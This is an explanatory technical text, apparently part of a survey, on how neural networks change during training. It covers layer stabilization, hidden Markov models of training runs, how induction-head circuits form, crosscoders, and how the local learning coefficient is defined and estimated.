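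Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and found that its first layer settled slightly after its second. They suggested that their much larger training set might explain this difference from earlier results. They also compared the model with separate networks trained to predict the next word's part of speech or the article's topic. Similarity to the part-of-speech network was highest, while similarity to the topic network took longest to stabilize. Even two copies of the language model with different starting weights reached a similarity of only about 0.64, so a score well below 1 does not necessarily mean that two models have learned different things.

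*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) found that earlier layers also settled first in transformers, in all five Pythia models it tested, which had between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. It used CKA to compare what each attention and MLP layer added to the model's internal state during training with what it added at the last checkpoint. Larger models settled sooner. A fifth of the way through training, the average CKA score for the MLP layers was 0.8 in the largest model and around 0.5 in the two smallest.

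A different measure gives the same order in the smaller models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes each layer with a dictionary built from its activations and compares the dictionaries. In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers settled before training ended, and they did so in the last third. Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that small models settle late. But their claim that nearly all layers of larger models stabilize within the first 20% of training relies on CKA, which could miss later changes in low-variance directions.

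### Reading states from many runs

Comparing every checkpoint with every other produces a large table of scores but does not summarise the run. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce training to a short sequence of states. For each checkpoint, they calculated 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size, variance and the spread of each weight matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its inputs). They standardized each statistic and fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences from 40 runs with different random seeds.

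A hidden Markov model assumes that at any moment a run is in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has typical values of the statistics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Fitting the model estimates these values and chances from the data. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with a criterion that penalizes extra complexity, then mapped the states and the moves between them.

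The main example was a small transformer learning to add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks often show grokking, which means they memorize their training examples and only much later start to get new ones right. The fastest runs went straight from state 1 to state 3. Slower runs passed through state 2, or through states 5 and 2. The overall size of the weights fell by a moderate amount on the fast route, and by too little or too much on the slow ones.

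Hu and colleagues call states 2 and 5 detours, meaning that some successful runs skip them and that runs which spend more time in them tend to converge more slowly. To identify detours, they predicted each run's convergence time from the fraction of its checkpoints in each state. The predictions explained 98% of the variation in convergence time for modular addition, but only 9% for an ordinary image classifier, where all 40 runs followed the same route.

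The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because a run that takes longer to converge will have more of its checkpoints in the states that come before convergence. Hu and colleagues say that they were not forecasting. Their interventions are more informative, because they show that the detours came from the training setup and not from the task. Adding a standard normalization layer and using smaller batches made the modular-addition network converge about 30 times faster, and the detours disappeared. Removing stabilizing parts from the image classifier had the opposite effect. Its map forked, and runs on the slow branch took about 7,260 steps on average to converge, compared with 3,530 on the fast one.

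The method needs many runs to tell a typical route from a detour, and these are hard to produce for large models. PolyPythias, with ten runs at each of five sizes, is small by this standard. The states also depend on which statistics researchers include, and a circuit could form without much effect on the average size or spread of the weights.

### A shared path in prediction space

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, ignored weights and activations and compared only predictions. They ran every checkpoint on the same 50,000 images and recorded the probability it gave to each of ten classes. Each checkpoint then became a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, because the tenth probability follows from the other nine. The distance between checkpoints u and v was

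$$d(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

where the inner sum runs over the classes and the outer one over the N images. The distance is zero if the two checkpoints make identical predictions.

The team trained networks in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimizer, data augmentation and starting weights, and collected 151,407 checkpoints. A method related to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which points are most spread out, reduced the space to three dimensions. These captured 76% of the structure in the distances, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. Architecture had the largest effect on a network's path, followed by the optimizer. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but made more progress per step. The OPT language models' losses on single tokens showed a similar pattern.

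Mao and colleagues suggest that networks fit the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. All their networks also began near the same point, where every class is equally likely, and most ended near the correct labels, so their paths had to be somewhat similar. To test how much this mattered, the team first trained some networks on random labels, which moved them to very different starting points, but their paths soon merged with the others.

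The weights showed no such common path. When the team added runs with new starting weights, the share of variation a few dimensions could explain fell in proportion to the number of runs. The predictions of different networks can therefore change in similar ways during training while their weights follow different paths, and this similarity is not evidence that the networks contain the same circuits.

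### What a random walk looks like

A smooth curve in a few dimensions can also come from pure chance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. If the walk has n steps and many dimensions, its position along the k-th principal component at step t is approximately

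$$x_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

They checked this with a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the match was very close. Plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk. The walk has no stages, but someone who saw this curve for a training run might take the turn for a boundary between two.

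The walk also appears to have few dimensions. The variance along the k-th component shrinks as 1/k², so the first three components account for about 83% of the total. On the measure Mao and colleagues used, three dimensions would capture about 92% of a single long random walk, more than the 76% they found.

This doesn't undo their result, because they analyzed thousands of runs together. Independent random walks in a large space move in different directions, so adding more of them should steadily reduce the share that three dimensions can explain. The share fell this way for the weights but not for the predictions. The warning does apply to PCA plots of a single run, which need a random walk of the same length for comparison. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, cite the same work as a caution against studying the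 loss landscape through a few dimensions, and instead use the local learning coefficient to divide training into stages.

### When are two training states equivalent?

Two checkpoints may have similar activations or belong to the same hidden state and still develop differently afterwards. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) proposes treating two checkpoints as equivalent, for a given disturbance to training and a given number of steps, if they respond alike to that disturbance as training continues over those steps.

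Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. From each of 114 checkpoints, training continued in two branches that used the same batches in the same order. In one branch, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps. The response was the difference between the branches in the logarithm of the test loss after 500 steps. Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint with different batches, to see how much of the response belonged to the checkpoint and how much was noise:

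$$\rho_{\text{state}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}+\sigma^2_{\text{continuation}}} = 0.934$$

After 500 steps, about 93% of this variance came from differences between checkpoints. The share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, as noise from continued training built up.

Truong then looked for the same information in the checkpoints themselves, using fifteen descriptors of the singular values of the weights, the geometry of the activations, and the gradients and optimizer. The size of the weights and the training and test losses already predicted most of what the descriptors measured. The remainder still helped predict whether a checkpoint would respond more or less strongly than others in the same run, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46.

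The descriptors did not pass the harder test of matching checkpoints across runs. Truong used them to pair each checkpoint with one that should respond in the same way, taken from an independently trained run. Adding the descriptors to the losses and weight size reduced the average mismatch in response by 16.1%. But when Truong shuffled the descriptors' extra information between runs, which should have made it useless, the typical reduction was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real data.

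Truong tested whether the method could detect a signal by adding an artificial one. Detection became reliable at a strength of 0.71, while the strength measured in the real descriptors was 0.09. A strong signal shared across runs is therefore unlikely, but the experiment would probably have missed a weak one. It also covered only one task, one architecture and one kind of disturbance.

Even so, the result raises the standard for any compact summary of a checkpoint. A summary can predict what happens within a run without showing that two checkpoints from different runs are in the same state. Hu and colleagues, for example, sort checkpoints from 40 runs into the same few hidden states using weight sizes and singular values, which are close to some of the quantities Truong tested. But they did not disturb training at two checkpoints in the same state to see whether both would respond alike.

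Truong suggests describing a checkpoint by its responses to several disturbances, then testing whether that description predicts its response to a new one. Truong has not yet run this experiment, which would require the optimizer state as well as the weights, so many published checkpoints could not be used. Susceptibilities also measure responses, but researchers estimate them by sampling weights near a checkpoint, without continuing training.

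## How do known circuits form during training?

Circuit tracking identifies which components changed during training, whereas summary measures such as those Truong tested describe each checkpoint only as a whole. Researchers start with a computation they already understand in a trained model and trace its parts back through earlier checkpoints.

### Working backward from a finished circuit

Researchers first find the circuit by intervening on the trained model. Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. Activation patching, which Kendiukhov describes, tests whether a component can change the answer by itself. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activations from that run and substitute them into the same component while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component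 carries information that determines the city.

Researchers define a score for each part of the known circuit, such as an attention head, compute it at every checkpoint, and compare when it rises with when the behavior appears. If a head's score rises only after the behavior has appeared, something else must have produced the behavior at first. If the two rise together, the head may be the cause, or a third change may have caused both.

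### How the two heads of the induction circuit work together

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's internal state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, attends most to the tokens whose keys match, and adds their values to the current token's state.

In the "Ada Kowalska" example, a single ordinary head can't perform induction, because in the first layer the key at "Kowalska" contains no information about the token before it. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies information about "Ada" into the state at "Kowalska". The induction head uses this information to build its keys, so the query at the second "Ada" matches the key at "Kowalska". Olsson and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's keys depend on another head's output.

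They scored the heads as follows:

- The previous-token score is the average attention from each token to the one just before it, measured on ordinary text.
- The prefix-matching score uses 25 random tokens repeated four times. It is the average attention from a token to the tokens that came right after it in earlier copies.
- The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head raises the prediction of the token it attends to, compared with other tokens.

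They measured the behavior with what they call the in-context-learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

### What was causal in the 2022 evidence

In models with more than one layer, the gain from context was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there in models of every size up to 13 billion parameters. Prefix-matching scores jumped over the same period. Losses on individual tokens also changed as expected if induction heads were forming. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

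All of this is correlational. For causal evidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here σ(α) is a fraction between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Kowalska" can now contain information about "Ada" without using an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The change would also help any other computation that uses the previous token, so it doesn't isolate induction completely.

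The ablations are stronger evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning from the start of the window to the end of training. In small models with MLPs, the team considered the result only suggestive evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning, since attention and MLP layers can also produce it together.

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their larger models, so the evidence there is mainly timing. Each of those models had only one training run and 14 or 15 checkpoints. The team acknowledges that the window might be when a network first learns to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

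A model's mechanism can also change later in training while its score stays constant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that some induction heads later turn into "function vector" heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. These heads come to dominate in-context learning, so induction heads may explain its sudden improvement early in training without explaining most of it in the finished model.

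### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Scores from a normal run can't show which part delays the others, because all the parts change together. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training. They used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to copy the answer from the context. The loss leveled off while the model was guessing between the two labels, then went through a phase transition, falling sharply as accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%.

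Singh and colleagues then retrained the network with some activations fixed, from the first step, at ideal values, a method they call clamping. The network didn't have to learn the clamped part, so the loss curve showed how quickly it learned the rest.

| Part supplied from the start | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Almost the same |
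| Everything the previous-token head does | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Finding the right label | Smooth decline |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head's work and the copying | Nearly smooth decline |

They concluded that the sudden drop comes from three parts that learn smoothly on their own: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this can happen. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the parts, and let the circuit work only as well as their product. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

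$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

When all three strengths are 0.1, a grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, a starts growing at a rate of 0.9, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially. Improving one part hardly lowers the loss while the others are weak, which produces the plateau. As each part strengthens, the others grow faster.

The data affect which part of the circuit delays its formation. When Singh and colleagues used more characters, only matching took longer to learn, and when they used more labels, only copying took much longer. Most earlier work had focused on matching and treated copying as easy. Researchers had also often used attention to the previous token to track progress toward an induction head, but supplying that attention pattern hardly changed the timing of the drop in loss.

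The experiment also shows that scores can be misleading. A score for copying, measured at checkpoints from the normal run, rose suddenly because copying depended on the other parts. Copying improves smoothly when it is the only thing the network has to learn. Clamping reveals this, but it requires a new training run and a precise idea of what each part should do. Singh and colleagues had both for a tiny network with an artificial task, but nobody has such a complete account of a large model.

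### A simpler solution can get in the way

The plateau before a circuit forms may also contain a different solution. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence had its own probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context. With k possible tokens, the best estimate of the chance that token j follows token i is

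$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where N is the number of times that any token has followed i so far, and c is the number of times it was j. If there are two tokens, X and Y, and Y followed X six times out of eight, the estimate is 7/10. A "statistical" induction head can compute this by spreading its attention over all the tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current one.

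The models learned this in three stages, which Edelman and colleagues identified by comparing the models' predictions with those of several simple strategies. The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted each token according to its overall frequency in the sequence, and after a plateau switched quickly to counting pairs. When the team trained models on sequences where overall frequencies didn't help, those models learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The simpler strategy therefore probably delayed the better one, although changing the data may also have made pairs easier to learn for other reasons.

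Edelman and colleagues also analyzed a simplified model mathematically. After one step of gradient descent, its second layer had begun to match identical tokens, while its first layer still favored the current token over the previous one. The first layer began to favor the previous token only after the second step, because its learning signal depended on the second layer. This dependence agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that the parts of the circuit affect one another's learning, but the order was less clear in actual transformers. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the setting also assumes unlimited training data. With a limited set of chains, a model could also memorize them.

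### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

An attention head can do several jobs, so researchers also track features, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to recognizable properties of the text, such as a plural noun. They can find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary.

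An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works poorly on another, and the entries of two dictionaries don't line up, just as neurons in separate runs don't. Researchers can match entries by comparing their directions or the tokens that activate them, but a feature may change in both respects as training continues. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains. It approximates the activations x at checkpoint c as

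$$x_c \approx b_c + \sum_i f_i\,d_{i,c}$$

where b is a constant. Each feature i has a single strength f on a given token, shared by all checkpoints, but a separate direction d for each one. Training keeps the reconstruction error low while penalizing the use of many features.

The length of d measures how much a feature contributes at each checkpoint, after scaling to make the checkpoints comparable. If a feature has lengths of 0.02, 0.8 and 0.9 at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it probably appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000. If the angle between its directions at the last two checkpoints is large, it rotated between them. A later length near zero would mean the feature had vanished.

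According to Barez and colleagues, features for particular tokens and surface patterns form before more abstract ones, including features shared between languages. Many features start out noisy and gradually take on a clear meaning. Their directions keep rotating after their meaning has settled, then stabilize. A probe or feature direction found early in training may therefore stop working even though the model still represents the same property.

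The survey has less evidence of individual features disappearing. Its clearest example of a temporary structure is a whole ability. Small models trained on artificial data learned to use the context, then later relied on memorized answers instead, while the training loss was still falling.

The dictionary can also create apparent changes. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders can be unstable across random seeds, so two dictionaries may divide the same activations differently. In a crosscoder, the penalty can push a weak direction to zero and make a feature seem to appear later than it did. Repeating the analysis with new seeds would help with the first problem, and probing earlier checkpoints for the same property would help with the second.

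### Structures that a backward-looking score misses

Scores based on the finished circuit can miss structure that disappears before training ends. In Edelman and colleagues' transformers, the first layer temporarily favored looking back an odd number of tokens (one, three, five), although only the previous token was useful. A previous-token score would detect only part of this pattern, and a prefix-matching score would miss the strategy based on overall token frequencies.

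One remedy is to compare each checkpoint with several possible strategies, as Edelman and colleagues did, but researchers have to think of the strategies first. Another is to search for the circuit again at every checkpoint. Kendiukhov describes research that did this for facts a model learns in further training. The set of components in the circuit changed quickly at first, then settled while the computation within it kept improving. Circuits in the middle and deeper layers developed before those nearer the input. Searching every checkpoint takes much more computing than tracking a known score, and it still finds circuits only for behaviors that someone has chosen to test.

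### Redundant heads and the limits of a circuit

Singh and colleagues found that removing one head at a time can miss important heads. Removing the strongest induction head from their trained model lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head reached about 98% accuracy with the others in its layer switched off, and the others together did as well without it. The team therefore recommends also testing each head with the rest of its layer removed. Even this test doesn't show what a head did during training. Networks trained with only one second-layer head eventually solved the task just as well but took longer, so the extra heads had helped the full model learn faster, even though it could do without them once trained.

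Redundancy also makes it hard to say where a circuit ends. The same model had three previous-token heads, two of which fed more than one induction head, so researchers could count one large circuit or several overlapping ones. Models can perform induction in different ways. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 work out the position of the earlier token and move one place forward, without using the previous-token mechanism. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test on random tokens also helped translate between English, French and German.

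One approach is to define a circuit by its computation and measure how much of the model's performance that description explains. In a replication published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replaced the attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealized ones. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the head would cause. For the induction head, the standard induction rule prevented about 65% of the increase, and also matching on the last two tokens prevented another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution was still unexplained, even in one of the simplest models that has such a head.

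## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights near a solution. It is low if the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much. Researchers estimate it by making many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint and comparing their losses with the checkpoint's. Unlike tracking a circuit through training, this doesn't require identifying a circuit first.

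### Why neural networks are singular

Statisticians call a model regular if different settings of its weights always give different predictions, and if a very small change to the weights, in any direction, changes the predictions roughly in proportion. A straight line fitted to scattered points meets both conditions, because any change in its slope or height moves the line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

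Neural networks meet neither condition. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) list several reasons in *From Global to Local*. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged, so each solution lies on a continuous curve or surface of equally good ones.

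Some of this freedom exists only at certain weight values. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. If nothing in the data activates a ReLU neuron, its outgoing weights have no effect. The amount of freedom can therefore change during training even though the number of weights stays the same.

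### Measuring the volume of good weights

Let w\* be a setting of the weights at which the loss L has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights inside the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written λ, by how this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

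Here c is a constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. If m is 1, the logarithmic factor disappears.

Suppose there is one weight and the loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. If the weight is unused, every value gives the minimum loss, so the interval doesn't shrink as ε does and the LLC is 0.

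Two weights u and v might have the loss (u + v)², for example if they are the outgoing weights of two identical neurons. The weights with loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width shrinks in proportion to √ε while its length stays fixed, so the LLC is 1/2, the same as for a single weight.

| Loss | Weights | Volume within ε of the minimum | LLC | Curvatures at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
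| w² | 1 | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 (unused weight) | 1 | constant | 0 | 0 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 4 and 0 |
| u²v² | 2 | roughly ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 0 and 0 |

The last row gives the loss of a two-layer network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, when the correct output is always zero. The weights with low loss form a cross along the two axes. This cross is widest at the center, and the extra area there adds the logarithmic factor.

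When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. When the loss is the sum of d squared weights, the good region is a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2. Every regular model with d weights has this same LLC. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective number of weights.

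The LLC can depend on the size of the ball. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the ball can never raise the LLC. For the loss u²v⁴ at the point u = 0, v = 1, a small ball gives 1/2 because v⁴ is nearly constant there, while a ball that reaches points where v = 0 gives 1/4.

### The LLC as a count of bits

Each bit of information about the weights can halve the volume they might occupy. Halving the permitted error ε shrinks the good volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ additional bits. For example, one more bit of precision in w makes the excess loss four times smaller if the loss is w², and 16 times smaller if it is w⁴. A network with a low LLC can get closer to the optimum with little additional information about its weights.

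This is a measure of complexity for one particular model, which may not match the complexity of the task. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)\,f_2(x)$$

Let f₁ return its input unchanged and f₂ be a random lookup table. The simple function f₁ has a learning coefficient of 1/2, while the lookup table has 1/16, because small changes to w near zero hardly affect w⁸. The paper that gives this example calls it contrived and suggests that the weights of a real network act more like the source code of a program. Still, a low LLC does not by itself show that a network has learned something simple in the everyday sense.

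### What the Hessian and Fisher information miss

The usual tool for studying a minimum is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in perpendicular directions. A related matrix, the Fisher information, records how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights:

$$I_{jk}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_k}\right]$$

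If the model matches the true distribution exactly, the two matrices are equal at the minimum. A regular model has no direction in which the Fisher information is zero.

In the table, halving the number of nonzero curvatures gives the right LLC for w² and (u + v)². It fails for w⁴, which has zero curvature, like an unused weight, even though the loss depends on w. The Hessian's trace, which is the sum of the curvatures, mainly reflects the directions of largest curvature. Some older measures of flatness use the logarithm of the product of the curvatures, which has no finite value if any curvature is zero.

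The LLC does not depend on how steep a quadratic direction is. The losses w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2, so picturing the LLC as the width of a valley is misleading. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the estimated LLC and the Hessian trace in 100 runs of a small network learning addition modulo 53, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. The two rose and fell together until the network generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise.

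The LLC also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor and does not change the exponent. Rescaling a ReLU network's layers changes its Hessian without changing its function. Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their LLC estimates stayed the same. However, they had to set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling, so the ordinary estimator is not automatically invariant to it.

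### From volumes to average losses

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw samples from a probability distribution over weights near w\*, called the local posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

L with the label n is the average loss on n training examples. The first term favors weights with low loss, and the second favors weights close to w\*. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss counts, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly distance counts. The estimate is the average excess loss of the samples, multiplied by nβ:

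$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

An average loss can give the exponent of a volume. If we leave out the localization term and assume that V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume of weights with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by e^(−nβε). The excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. Samples for 100w² stay ten times closer to the minimum than samples for w², but their average excess loss is the same.

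Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following Watanabe's result, which connects the average loss at this temperature to the free-energy formula, where λ multiplies log n. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average excess loss of 0.01 nats would give an LLC of about 724.

### Sampling with noisy gradient descent

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) supplies the samples. It is ordinary SGD with a pull back toward the checkpoint and some random noise. Starting from w\*, each step changes the weights by

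$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

where η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a batch of m examples, and ξ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A sequence of such steps is called a chain. The loss usually rises at first as the weights spread out from w\*. Researchers discard this part, called the burn-in, and average the losses that come after it.

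With small batches, a sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. On a small ReLU network, the two gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

The step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the chain diverge. Lau and colleagues check for such errors by computing the probability that a more exact sampler would accept each step, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

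The temperature is chosen partly for convenience. With a large dataset, the recommended β requires very small steps and so long chains. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced nβ with m/log m, which is about 22 for their batches of 100. For a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. Covering the whole training run took about 200 GPU hours, although later runs with fewer chains took about two TPU hours each. Running several chains reduces noise and makes it easier to spot one that has gone wrong. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which smoothed the curve over training.

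Localization involves a compromise. If γ is too small, a chain can escape to a better solution elsewhere. If it is too large, the pull toward w\* overwhelms the effect of the data. For a single weight with loss aw², the estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}$$

instead of exactly 1/2. With nβ at 22 and γ at 100, the values for the two-layer model, a loss of w² gives about 0.15 and a loss of 100w² gives 0.49. In theory the LLC ignores curvature, but an estimate at these settings does not. Lau and colleagues have only conjectured that, for suitable γ, this soft pull gives the same answer as a ball with a sharp edge.

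### Tests against known answers

Mathematicians have found exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and factor analysis among them. Deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, are the most useful kind for testing. A single matrix could do the same computation as the whole network, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the network's loss landscape is highly singular. Researchers can also make these networks as large as they like.

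Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 of these networks, with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed the theoretical values. This was also true when they first trained the network with SGD and estimated the LLC at the point it reached. But the formula they used gives the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, so it provides only a lower bound on the LLC of the particular solution they tested.

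Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark without this gap. They constructed solutions whose own LLC they could calculate, including more typical ones and the most degenerate ones, which have the lowest LLC. They tested five samplers on networks of about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights, with 100 problems in each set. Each estimate came from one chain of 50,000 steps, of which they discarded the first 90%.

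Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. Two adaptive versions, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, give each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients. They were accurate over a wider range of settings, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 weights, and it was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million.

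Plain SGLD was more accurate than the adaptive samplers in some cases. On a separate set of networks with up to about 10,000 weights, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Calculating the exact value at typical solutions is too slow for larger networks, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues.

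Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. For a loss of w⁴, which has one such direction, this rule would give 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. Success on the benchmark therefore does not guarantee accurate estimates for networks in which some weights have only this weaker effect on the loss.

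Cullen and colleagues provide a test on nonlinear networks. They derived the LLC of two-layer networks that square their hidden neurons' inputs. For addition modulo p with K hidden neurons, a typical solution has

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$$

The network has 3pK weights, and each hidden neuron loses one effective weight because rescaling its connections changes nothing. The estimates rose linearly with both p and K, as predicted, but this is a weak test because the total number of weights does too. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, only 0.6% below half the number of weights. The absolute values were not tested.

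For ordinary networks, there is no exact LLC to compare the estimates with. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. A network with 1.9 million weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits, had an estimated LLC of only about 1,000, compared with about 930,000 for a regular model of that size. But the chains had just 400 steps, and Lau and colleagues warn that short chains give values that are too low, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

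### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from mid-training is rarely at one. The sampler may then find points nearby with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues saw sampling chains drop from one solution to a better one. Smaller step sizes helped but required longer chains.

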